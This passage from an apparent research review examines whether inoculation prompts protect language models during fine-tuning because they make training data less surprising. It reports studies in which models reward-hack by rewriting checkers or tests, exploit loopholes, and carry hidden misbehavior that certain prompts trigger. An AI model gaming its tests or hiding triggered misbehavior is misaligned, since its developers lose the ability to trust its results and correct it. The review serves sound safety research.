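However, the expected reward is π only if it is calculated using the token that will count as a match. An animal has to form its expectation before the outcome. If a model did the same while choosing among "cat", "chicken" and "dog" with probabilities 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, and the words occurred as often as it predicted, its expected reward would be the probability of a match, 0.21² + 0.69² + 0.10², or about 0.53. The error on a match would then be 0.47 for any of the three words, while 1 − π is 0.31 for "chicken" and 0.90 for "dog".

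This reward also depends only on the dataset. In the inoculation experiments, a cheating program would receive 1 because it was the training example, and a correct program would receive 0. If the developers swapped the examples, the rewards would swap too. For an ordinary prompted model, "reward prediction error" in this sense is just 1 − π, and it doesn't measure how rewarding the behavior itself is.

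### Supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient

Even with a reward for matching, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning produce different updates. As in the two-answer example with r₀ = 0, the average on-policy update to the example's logit is π(1 − π), while the supervised update is 1 − π. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, write the supervised gradient as a policy gradient with a weight that makes up the difference:

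supervised gradient = average over sampled answers y of [ match(y) / π(y) × ∇log π(y) ]

Here match(y) is 1 if y is the example and 0 otherwise. An example with probability 0.01 would turn up on average once in a hundred samples, and the weight would make it count a hundred times.

If the reward is match(y)/π(y), its expected value is π × 1/π = 1, however likely the example is. The reward prediction error on a match is therefore 1/π − 1, which is 99 when π is 0.01. Dividing by π corrects the gradient of the plain matching reward but loses its convenient error of 1 − π.

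Wu and colleagues argue that the weight causes unstable training and poor generalization because it grows without limit as π approaches zero. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) repeats the point about unbounded variance. But that variance would arise only if a developer estimated the gradient by sampling answers and waiting for one to match the example. Supervised fine-tuning uses the example every time, so the weight cancels and the norm of the logit gradient never exceeds √2.

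Removing the weight still changes training a great deal. Wu and colleagues' method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability π, treating π as a constant. The change to the token's own logit becomes π(1 − π) instead of 1 − π, so tokens with probabilities near 0.5 have the most influence and very unlikely ones have almost none.

The researchers trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and tested them on five benchmarks. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.92 to 18.01 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and to 31.58 percent with Dynamic Fine-Tuning. On Olympiad Bench, a set of competition problems, ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 15.88 to 12.63 percent, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised it to 27.08 percent. The other four models also had higher average accuracy with Dynamic Fine-Tuning than with ordinary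 fine-tuning.

These gains support the reinforcement-learning interpretation only indirectly, because the derivation concerns the probability of a whole answer, while the successful version applies the weight to each token separately. Weighting whole answers by their probability left average accuracy at 15.75 percent, slightly below the untrained model, because those probabilities are so small that the gradient nearly vanishes.

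Giving unlikely tokens less weight can also prevent a model from learning what it does not know. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.24 to 36.62 percent, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered it to 30.14. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across eight models and 27 benchmarks. Objectives that give unlikely tokens less weight did better than the ordinary loss where the model was already strong and worse where it was weak. *PriFT* (2026) reports that Dynamic Fine-Tuning reinforces itself, pushing likely tokens toward certainty more strongly than ordinary fine-tuning does.

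Wu and colleagues describe their reinforcement-learning formula as "solely" a "theoretical lens". The formula shows exactly how two training methods weight likelihood differently, but it is not evidence that a prompted model undergoing supervised fine-tuning receives or predicts a reward.

### Penalties for drifting from a reference model

In reinforcement learning, likelihood can be part of the reward that training actually uses. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from a reference model, usually the version they started with. The penalized reward is

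r − β log(π / π_ref)

where π_ref is the probability under the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. On average over the model's own outputs, the logarithm of the ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

This penalty can create a reward prediction error even if the task rewards every answer equally. Suppose cheating and honest work both earn 1, β is 0.1, and training has raised the probability of cheating from 0.01 to 0.5. The penalized reward is 0.61 for cheating and 1.07 for honest work. Cheating therefore has an advantage of −0.23, which pushes the model back toward the reference. If honest work earned 0, the penalty would reduce cheating's advantage from 0.5 to 0.27.

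But the ratio measures only how far a probability has moved, so an answer whose probability has stayed at 0.01 has no penalty, and neither does one that has stayed at 0.99. The penalty is also often small. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 on their mathematics tasks, at which a fiftyfold increase in an answer's probability would bring a penalty of about 0.004.

The reference model normally receives the same prompt as the model in training. At the start of training, an inoculation prompt therefore raises the probability of a cheat equally under both models (π and π_ref), and the penalty stays at zero for every answer. A zero penalty gives no reason to treat the higher likelihood of a prompted cheat as a smaller reward prediction error.

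### The log-ratio as an advantage

A stronger result applies once training under such a penalty has reached its optimum. To derive it, start with a model that takes a single action a and earns r(a), and define

π*(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β) over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(a) = β log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the average penalized reward of any policy π gives

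average penalized reward = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π*, and the best attainable average is β log Z, which is the optimal value V*. Rearranging the expression for r(a) then gives

β log(π*(a) / π_ref(a)) = r(a) − V*

For text, the reward for a token must also include what the model can earn afterward, so r(a) becomes r + V*(next):

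β log(π* / π_ref) = r + V*(next) − V*(now)

The right side has the form of a temporal-difference error with no discounting. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives this equation for language models and identifies the result as the optimal advantage. V* includes future penalties, but the right side leaves out the penalty for the current token. If that penalty is included, the error is zero for every token, because the optimal policy has adjusted its probabilities to balance rewards against penalties.

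The two-answer example shows which quantity matches the advantage. The table uses a reward of 1 for cheating and a β of 0.5.

| Reference probability of cheating | Optimal probability if honest work earns 0 | β log(π*/π_ref) if honest work earns 0 | β log(π*/π_ref) if honest work earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.004 | 0 |

In the third column, the advantage shrinks as cheating becomes more likely under the reference model, much as 1 − p does. The advantage is zero throughout the last column because the optimal policy leaves the reference probabilities unchanged when both answers receive the same reward.

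Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, using β log(π/π_ref) as an implicit reward, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and a reference model assign to a response. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model this way to summarize Reddit posts. They then changed the salary and seniority in a correct summary of a job offer to wrong values. Both errors were identifiable from the token-level rewards, although training had only compared whole summaries. This was a qualitative example rather than a systematic test.

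DPO also shows that a better response need not be more likely. Developers commonly fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference model. DPO can then make both the preferred and the rejected responses less likely while widening the gap between their implicit rewards.

Rafailov and colleagues show that any language model is optimal for some reward function. Its logits can be treated as the expected future rewards of its tokens. If they are, and β is set to 1, the softmax formula makes each token's log-probability equal to its advantage, so its surprisal is the advantage with the sign reversed.

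That reversal works against the comparison with dopamine. If an inoculation prompt raised the probability of a cheating token from 0.01 to 0.5, the token's advantage would increase from −4.61 to −0.69. The prompt would have made cheating look better, but the original argument requires a positive error that shrinks. The reward function is also inferred from the model's behavior, so it need not match anything a developer would reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a related proof that the logits of a model trained on next-token prediction encode a reward, but the proof assumes that the training data consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations. Applying it to a dataset of cheats would mean assuming that cheating is near-optimal.

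The log-ratio identity also does not help with a prompted model that is about to be trained, because that model is its own reference, so the log-ratio is zero for every output, however likely.

### Confidence as the reward

Some developers reward a model for being sure of itself. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, list several such methods, including ones that use the probability or log-probability of the model's own response as its reward. If the reward is the total log-probability, the expected reward is minus the entropy, and

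reward prediction error = entropy − surprisal

This is a true identity, and it holds during training, but the sign is again the opposite of what the comparison with dopamine requires. If a model gives two answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the reward prediction error is about +0.22 for the likely answer and −1.98 for the unlikely one, so the surprising answer is worse than expected.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested a related reward called self-certainty in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. It measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the response. It is high when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, and it does not depend directly on which token the model samples. Their method, Intuitor, uses GRPO with self-certainty in place of a correctness score.

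Training Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor on 7,500 mathematics problems, without the correct answers, raised its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 54.4 to 61.2 percent. GRPO, which used the correct answers, raised it to 63.6 percent. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3 to 15.3 percent, while GRPO lowered it to 8.5 percent.

The confidence scores had to come from the model as it changed during training. When a fixed copy of the original model supplied them, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append an extra problem that it had already solved. This raised its confidence score while its accuracy collapsed.

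He et al. found that updating the scorer does not remove the danger over longer training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five rewards based on confidence or agreement between answers, and performance eventually got worse in nearly every setting they tried. Self-certainty was among the slowest to deteriorate, which may explain why Zhao et al. saw stable training. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, since each additional token lowers that probability. Two rewards based on average entropy led to repetition. Even when they combined the most stable settings for a reward based on majority votes, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

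They explain this pattern as the model sharpening preferences it already has. For majority voting, they prove that the model converges on its initial majority answer if that answer stays the most common and each update makes it more likely. They also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, with log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model grew more confident without any change in whether its most likely answer was right. Sharpening on problems it got wrong could still help with other problems, if its confidence on those was a better guide to correctness.

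Kwiatkowski and colleagues use likelihood as a reward in a way that depends on outside information. Their models write out some reasoning and then earn a reward equal to the probability, or log-probability, of a reference answer given that reasoning. With log-probability, the gradient is the average of

log π(answer | reasoning) × ∇log π(reasoning) + ∇log π(answer | reasoning)

The first term is a policy gradient whose reward is the log-probability of the answer. The second is an ordinary supervised gradient. An improbable line of reasoning can receive a high reward if it makes the reference answer likely, so the likelihood of the reasoning is still separate from the likelihood used as its reward.

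On MATH, a Llama model with three billion parameters reached 43.3 percent accuracy with the log-probability reward when it always chose its most likely token, close to the 42.7 percent it reached with rewards for correct answers. On long proofs, the model learned nothing when the reward was the plain probability of the reference answer, because that probability was practically zero. The log-probability reward worked as well as supervised fine-tuning there, but the reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about nine, so the method had largely turned into supervised fine-tuning.

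In all these methods, likelihood is a reward because a developer made it one. A prompted model trained on fixed examples, or rewarded for passing tests, has no such reward. When the reward is the model's own confidence, making a behavior more likely tends to increase the behavior's reward instead of making that reward less surprising.

### Active inference

Active inference is a theory of the brain that has no separate notion of reward. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) starts from the premise that an organism can survive only in a limited range of states. A fish is usually in water, for example, so being out of it is very surprising. To survive, an organism must therefore keep its average surprise low, where surprise is the negative log-probability of what it senses.

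An organism cannot calculate this surprise directly, because many hidden causes could produce the same sensation. It can instead minimize free energy, which equals the surprise plus a measure of how wrong its beliefs about those causes are. That measure is never negative, so free energy is never less than the surprise. Perception lowers free energy by improving the beliefs, and action lowers it by changing what the organism senses.

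Expectations can serve as goals when an agent acts to fulfill them. Friston and colleagues simulated an agent that expected to move along a looping, chaotic path. Its environment would have brought it to rest, but it stayed on the path by acting to reduce the mismatch with its expectations. The researchers also solved the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which a car must first back away from its goal to gain enough momentum to climb a hill. Their method reproduced the policies that reinforcement learning finds, although it had no term for reward or value.

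One objection is that an agent that minimizes surprise should sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. Friston and colleagues answer that this works only for a while, as when people go to bed. Eventually the agent would become dehydrated, which is a surprising state for an organism of its kind.

Later work makes the link to reward explicit. *Hierarchical Active Inference* equates an outcome's incentive value with its prior log-probability, so an outcome the agent values less is by definition more surprising. *Decision, Inference, and Information* shows that under a uniform reference policy, active inference gives the same policy as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for keeping its choice of actions random as well as for succeeding. That policy has the same exponential form as π*.

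The theory therefore offers a principled way to treat low reward as a form of surprise, but critics doubt that one set of predictions can serve as both beliefs and desires. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, point out that a belief should change if it does not match the world, while a desire gives a reason to change the world. Someone reaching for a mug needs to represent both that their hand is by their side and that they want it on the mug. People with addictions can also feel strongly compelled to take a drug that they expect not to enjoy.

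Supporters reply that predictions differ in precision, meaning how much weight they get relative to incoming evidence. If the prediction that the hand is on the mug is very precise, contradictory evidence from the senses doesn't change it, so the arm moves instead. Yon and colleagues object that giving the prediction more weight means giving the evidence less, although people do monitor their hands as they reach and correct the movement if something disturbs it. Yon and colleagues suggest that newer models with separate predictions about states of the world and possible actions might solve the problem, but this would bring back much of the distinction that the theory removed.

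Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, defend the theory by arguing that the brain gives priority to certain predictions, called first priors, which can motivate action as desires do. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, considers the division between belief and desire unnecessary and defines desire as a series of inferences, from the agent's general emotional state down to the precision of its action plans. The dispute continues, and *Active inference and speech motor control* still describes it as troubling that the theory seems to prevent someone from believing one outcome is most likely while wanting another.

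Unexpected juice shows why the difference between forecasts and preferences matters for the comparison with language models. The juice is improbable under the monkey's forecast but probable under its preferences, which active inference represents as expectations. The dopamine burst fits the low probability in the forecast, while the juice's value corresponds to the high probability in the preferences. The calculation therefore needs two different probabilities, even if a brain stores both in the same form.

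An ordinary prompted model supplies only one relevant probability, that of the next token given the text so far. This probability comes from training data and changes with every prompt, whereas *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* says that surprise in Friston's theory "does not have to be learned because it defines the agent". An instruction to cheat can make a cheating program likely without making the program's result any more or less desirable. Active inference would therefore support the comparison only if there were independent evidence that token probabilities also act as the model's preferences about outcomes.

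## What the inoculation experiments show about the smaller gradient

The comparison with dopamine starts from the idea that an inoculation prompt protects a model by making the gradient smaller. Whether that idea is right doesn't depend on dopamine, and the inoculation experiments provide direct evidence about it. They give fair support to the weaker claim that prompts tend to protect better if they make the unwanted behavior more likely. There is less evidence that a smaller gradient is the cause, partly because researchers have mostly measured behavior, loss and the gradient's direction rather than its size.

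### Spanish in capital letters

Tan and colleagues tested whether a prompt could stop a model from learning one habit from its training examples without stopping it from learning another. They rewrote the answers to short mathematics problems to be correct, in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 used Spanish and capitals even for ordinary chat requests. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the model later answered such requests in English, though still often in capitals. When they used a sentence about capital letters instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

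A prompt that shrank the whole gradient evenly would have slowed the learning of both habits. The result makes sense only if the prompt removes mainly the part of the gradient that teaches Spanish and leaves most of the part that teaches capitals. So even here, we have to consider the gradient's direction as well as its size.

The wording of the prompt mattered too. For models trained on insecure code, Tan and colleagues wrote a prompt saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error. This prompt prevented most of the broad misbehavior, as did one calling the model a malicious, evil assistant. They also tried a meaningless string and a placebo with nearly the same wording as the prompt about errors, which said only that users often ask for code. Neither prevented most of the misbehavior.

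A further experiment changed how likely a behavior was without changing the words of the prompt. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in capitals when prompted with "You are Alice" and in Spanish when prompted with "You are Bob". They then trained it on the capitalized Spanish answers, using one of these sentences as the inoculation prompt. "You are Bob" protected against Spanish about as well as the explicit instruction, which it had not done before the first round of training. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, and the researchers could not explain why.

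Tan and colleagues also measured the log-probability of ten fixed responses at intervals during the same model's training. The responses showed only one of the two habits, and the system prompt was a neutral one asking for a single word. With Spanish inoculated, the capitalized English responses soon became almost certain, while the lower-case Spanish ones quickly stopped becoming more likely.

The curves measure what the model had learned to do without the inoculation prompt, not the gradient itself. They would look much the same if the gradient had been small, if it had pointed in a different direction, or if training had changed only how the model responds to the inoculation prompt. The study used only supervised fine-tuning, so there was no reward to predict.

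One of its results is hard to explain by surprise alone. Fine-tuning on unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also made models misbehave more broadly, and the prompt about a malicious, evil assistant substantially reduced this effect. It is hard to see why calling an assistant evil would make it much more likely to praise recorder solos. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives malice in the data and the prompt accounts for it. That may be right, but it is closer to the explanation Betley and colleagues favor, which is based on apparent intent, than to one based on the probability of the training text.

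### Do stronger prompts protect better?

Wichers and colleagues tested many prompts in each of several settings. For each prompt, they measured how much unwanted behavior it elicited before training and how well the model behaved after training with it. These are the correlations between the two measurements.

| Unwanted behavior | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on programming tests | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
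| Agreeing with wrong answers in mathematics | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Harassment in replies to Reddit posts | Qwen 2 7B base | 0.69 |
| Rating restaurant reviews higher for mentioning ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |

Squaring these correlations shows that a straight line accounts for about a third to about four fifths of the variation. Some of that variation comes from the neutral and unrelated prompts, so the correlations partly reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts and are less informative about differences among the relevant ones.

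Some results did not fit this pattern. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected Gemma against agreeing with users' mistakes, but it was much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave". An example of a cheating solution protected Mixtral well even though it had not made the model cheat beforehand. Prompts asking for praise reduced how much the model praised users who were wrong, but it still agreed with them.

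The measure is also only an indirect measure of likelihood surprise. It records how often the model misbehaves in the responses it generates, which may not match the probability it assigns to the specific answers in the training data. For example, a model could often cheat by deleting a test and still assign a low probability to a hard-coded answer.

Wichers and colleagues sketch a model of why elicitation should matter. Suppose training continues until behavior under the training prompt matches the data. Then

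change in the trait without the prompt = k × (level in the data − level under the prompt before training)

The factor k is the share of the change from training that remains when the prompt is removed. Suppose a trait is scored from 0 to 100 and the training data score 90. Before fine-tuning, the model scores 10 without the inoculation prompt and 70 with it. Training with the prompt then has to add only 20 points. If k is 1, the model ends at 30 without the prompt, compared with 90 after ordinary fine-tuning. If the prompt instead raised the score to 95, training would lower it. The researchers saw one such overshoot when they trained GPT-4.1 mini with a prompt asking for brief responses.

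The difference in brackets closely resembles the error in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, since both subtract a current level from a target. But the target here is how much of a trait appears in the data, whether or not anyone rewards it. The formula also describes the total change by the end of training. A small gradient that persists for many steps can move a model as far as a large one that soon disappears, so under this formula the remaining gap matters more than the size of any single update.

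### Loss, direction and steering

Grant and colleagues examined the training process in the most detail. They compared inoculation prompts with preventative steering, using the same Qwen model, malicious answers and "evil" direction as in their gradient experiments. Preventative steering adds a fixed vector along that direction to the model's activations during training and removes it afterward. Like the prompts, it makes the model more evil while it trains.

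| Added during training | Loss before training, in nats | Gradient along the "evil" direction | Evil score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.70 | 0.0122 | 91.7 |
| Inoculation prompts | 3.36 | 0.0023 | 31.6 |
| Steering vector | 3.97 | −0.0214 | 33.3 |

The third column is the average cosine between the evil direction and the change in activations that would lower the loss. A positive value means training pushes the activations in the evil direction. Neutral prompts left the cosine at 0.0145 and slightly raised the loss, to 3.83 nats.

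The inoculation prompts therefore made the data less surprising, as the original explanation requires. The drop of 0.345 nats means that the average token became about 1.4 times as likely, but the gradient may have shrunk by a much smaller factor. If every token had exactly the average surprisal, its probability would have risen from 2.5 to 3.5 percent and 1 − π would have fallen by about 1 percent. Surprisal varies widely between tokens, so the actual reduction could be considerably larger. The cosine can't be used to check this because it doesn't depend on the gradient's length.

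A fall in surprisal could still matter where 1 − π hardly changes, because it reduces how far training has to go. The implicit reward in *Anatomy of Post-Training* measures that distance as a constant times log (probability under the flawed supervision / probability under the original model). Suppose the supervision favors a cheat with probability 0.9, and a prompt raises the original model's probability from 0.01 to 0.5. With the constant set to 1, the implicit reward falls from log 90, or 4.50, to log 1.8, or 0.59. An equal rise in the log-probability of a far less likely cheat would lower the implicit reward just as much but barely change the logit gradient.

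Grant and colleagues then tested whether the change along the evil direction protected the model. They trained with inoculation prompts for one pass through the data while deleting that component of the gradient. The evil score was 1.1, compared with 1.2 when they left the gradient alone, so the prompts' effect did not depend on this component. The same deletion made steering less effective, raising its evil score from 23.6 to 43.2.

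Steering also shows that a defense of this general kind can work without making the data less surprising. Weak steering lowered the loss, which reached its minimum at a strength of 0.75. At a strength of 2 the loss was higher than with no steering, yet the model was much better protected, and at 9 the evil score fell to 2.8. If ε is the strength of steering and v the vector, the chain rule gives

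rate of change of the loss with ε = sum over tokens of (gradient at the activations · v)

The loss is lowest where this sum is zero. Beyond that point, the vector adds more of the evil direction than fits the data, so training shifts the model the opposite way. A large error can therefore protect a model if the resulting update points away from the evil direction.

Inoculation prompts might work differently from steering, so these results don't rule out surprise as the explanation for them. The results do show that a defense that adds an unwanted trait during training can work without lowering the loss. They also rule out the drop from 0.0122 to 0.0023 as the mechanism of inoculation, at least for this trait and model. Grant and colleagues repeated the initial gradient measurements and the behavioral tests for six traits and four models, but did not repeat the deletion experiment in every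 case. The size of the shift along a trait's direction did not predict which defense worked better. On a Llama model, steering shifted the gradient further than inoculation did, but it reduced the evil score only to 55.8, while inoculation reduced it to 0.9.

### The prompt as a switch

A rival explanation, conditionalization, is that the model learns the unwanted behavior but ties it to the prompt. The behavior seems to be gone when the prompt is absent, but would return if the prompt were restored. Nothing in the data discourages this, because the model is never trained without the prompt.

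A simple model shows how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart from behavior alone. In it, the log-odds of cheating are the sum of a general tendency and a contribution from the prompt, which is added only when the prompt is present. The general tendency starts at −4.6, a probability of 1 percent. Training continues until the language model cheats 99 percent of the time under the training prompt, and changes both parts equally if both can change.

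| Prompt during training | Cheating without the prompt afterward |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Meaningless, but able to become a switch | 50% |
| Raises cheating to 50%, but cannot become a switch | 50% |
| Raises cheating to 50% and can become a switch | 9% |

In the second row, the cheat is as unlikely with the prompt as without it, so the first gradient is no smaller. The prompt protects the model only by absorbing half the change. In the third row, the protection comes entirely from the smaller gap. The two rows give the same result, and a real inoculation prompt may well protect the model in both ways.

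The evidence for a switch is strong. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt about a malicious, evil assistant. The model seemed well behaved with no system prompt, but misbehaved when told that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI" or a direct, honest assistant. These prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code, so the misbehavior came from the training. Misbehavior under the inoculation prompt is weaker evidence, because there the model is explicitly told to be malicious.

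They also used data in which the assistant's answers to 90 personal questions match the biography of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time. They then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of them gave the name in at most 1 percent of responses. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close to 100 percent in the nine models where inoculation had worked. The prompt does not mention Hitler, so the models must have learned the persona thoroughly during training. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. Training with a differently worded inoculation prompt produced a persona that only very similar prompts could bring back.

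Betley and colleagues had used a control experiment with requests for insecure code to show that context prevents broad misbehavior. In GPT-4.1, this control had the same weakness. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when questions were framed as preparation for a class, and almost never when the wording was ordinary. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect.

Prompts that differ from the inoculation prompt in wording, and sometimes in meaning, can also switch the unwanted behavior on. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves inoculation to an earlier training stage and marks the unwanted data with a newly invented token. A system prompt with a quarantine cue raised the misalignment rate from 0.21 to 0.51, and negated versions of the inoculation prompt often still brought out the behavior. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation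 Prompting*, the prompts that revived the behavior most strongly produced activations close to those from the inoculation prompt. Similarity of activations predicted this better than similarity of text.

Some results are hard to explain with a switch alone. In the Spanish experiment, the model kept writing in capitals without the prompt, but it should have lost the capitals along with the Spanish if everything learned under the prompt depended on the prompt being present. Wichers and colleagues found that k was consistently close to 1 in their tests on traits such as playfulness and optimism, whereas a complete switch would make it zero. Nearly all of the change made under the prompt therefore carried over to ordinary requests.

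In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide another test by replacing the inoculation prompt with an adapter, a small set of additional parameters, trained to produce the unwanted trait. They freeze this adapter and attach it while a second adapter learns the task, then discard the first. The first adapter lowers the initial loss on the task data, and the finished model shows less of the unwanted trait. It also has fewer and weaker hidden triggers than a model trained with an inoculation prompt. The task adapter might still come to depend on the discarded one, but a user could not restore the discarded adapter by typing a sentence.

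The same study includes a behavior that no prompt could bring out. The researchers trained a model to write French in a cipher it did not know, hoping that it would learn the French without the cipher. Inoculation prompts failed to prevent it from learning the cipher, while the adapters succeeded. The prompts' failure fits the explanation from surprise well, because a prompt that cannot make the ciphered text more likely does not make the gradient smaller. The failure is harder to explain if inoculation prompts work as switches, since these prompts could have served as switches as well as any other sentence.

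### Whether meaningless prompts work

Prompts about nothing in particular gave models little or no protection, which suggests that conditionalization is not enough. Tan and colleagues found no protection from such prompts, and Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid the programming language C#, did much worse than instructions to cheat. Grant and colleagues found that models trained with random sentences kept 97 percent of the evil they would have had without them, and models trained with neutral instructions kept 95 percent. Prompts about flattery helped only sometimes, with evil scores ranging from 12.1 to 84.0.

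Other experiments support the opposite conclusion. Riché and colleagues cite earlier work in which inoculation prompts made traits conditional and suppressed wanted traits along with unwanted ones. In that work, placing an irrelevant fact before every training example often weakened the broad misbehavior caused by training on bad medical advice or insecure code. Varying the wording of a genuine inoculation prompt often weakened its protection, as expected if part of the effect came from the model recognizing a fixed string. In the Spanish and capitals setting, though, irrelevant prompts did not suppress either habit.

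Grant and colleagues found something similar when they varied the number of prompts. A model trained on sycophantic answers scored 94.1 for sycophancy with no defense, 41.1 when each example got one of three inoculation prompts at random, and 5.6 on average when every example got the same prompt. Three prompts that each describe the trait should explain the data about as well as one, but they are a less dependable cue, so the difference looks like conditionalization. Changing the system prompt between training and testing also removed most of the evil that remained after inoculation.

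The findings probably disagree largely because the studies measure different unwanted traits. Broad misbehavior is an indirect result of training on insecure code, and a small change of context may be enough to stop it. In the main experiments by Grant and colleagues, the evil answers are themselves the training data, and the model learns them far more firmly. So a meaningless prompt can work as a partial switch, but a prompt that describes the behavior usually protects better, and surprise is a reasonable explanation for the difference.

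Dubiński and colleagues come closest to varying surprise by degrees. They had models give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then fine-tuned each model under the same prompt on either its own answers or another model's. They discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a", because a model trained on exactly what it already says would hardly change. When tested with the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6 percent after training on a Qwen model's. In further tests with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, this conditional misalignment increased with the surprisal of the training data. Surprise therefore seems to affect how much a model learns even when most of what it learns appears only under the inoculation prompt. Less familiar answers may differ in other ways too,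 so these experiments don't isolate the effect of gradient size.

### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

In on-policy reinforcement learning, an inoculation prompt can speed up learning. In the two-answer example, it made the average update 25 times as large. If inoculation protected models only by reducing learning, it should often fail in this kind of training.

For EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole and trained Qwen 3 models on them, mostly versions with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to exploit the loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The team did not test whether models trained with that instruction stopped cheating without it, so the result is evidence about the speed of learning and not about inoculation.

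Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested inoculation in *Countdown-Code*. Their models had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. The models could edit both the solution file and the file that checks it, so they could earn the reward by rewriting the check to always pass. The models were first fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2 percent happened to cheat in this or a similar way. The fine-tuned models hardly ever cheated at first. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to cheat during reinforcement learning with GRPO, and in the final test it cheated on more than 96 percent of problems.

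The inoculation prompt described the loophole and said that using it would pass the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated on nearly every problem during training with this prompt, but almost never cheated when it was removed. However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved fewer problems without cheating early in training and only partly recovered. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked better, with almost no cheating and correct solutions to about 78 percent of problems.

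The model cheats nearly 100 percent of the time under one prompt and hardly at all under another, but it is less clear how much of this difference it learned in training. If the instruction alone made it cheat almost every time from the start, nearly every group of answers would have earned the same reward, and GRPO would have had little to learn from. If cheating rose gradually, the model learned a good deal, and what it learned depended on the prompt. Training with a meaningless prompt for comparison would have helped to separate these possibilities, but Khalifa and colleagues did not do this.

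The result also does not hold in every setting. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* used a programming environment in which Qwen3-4B could overwrite the tests that judged its code. Inoculation protected only partially, and its effect varied widely between runs. Once the prompt was removed, some models seldom cheated, while others cheated almost every time. The prompt that protected best also hurt performance on the programming problems the most.

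Results from much larger systems are more encouraging. Riché and colleagues cite a report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 percent in production reinforcement learning. Emergent misalignment here means the wider misbehavior that cheating can lead to, so a model could avoid it while still cheating on tests.

The kind of model may also matter. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent. Without the request, GPT-OSS still exploited about a quarter of the problems and Qwen fewer than 5 percent. If Qwen models tend to cheat mainly when asked, even without inoculation, the clean separation in Countdown-Code may be harder to reproduce in other model families.

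### Which connections get stronger

Fairly general permission to cheat has worked in production reinforcement learning, but in supervised fine-tuning, Wichers and colleagues got their best results from prompts that described the exact kind of cheating. A member of their team has proposed a reason. When a normally honest model cheats during on-policy training, it probably does so because of the prompt. Rewarding the cheat then likely strengthens the connection from the prompt to the cheat, and removing the prompt removes its influence. The answers in a fixed dataset come from elsewhere and may include misbehavior that the prompt does not encourage. Training has no existing connection to strengthen for that misbehavior, so the model may learn more of it as a general tendency.

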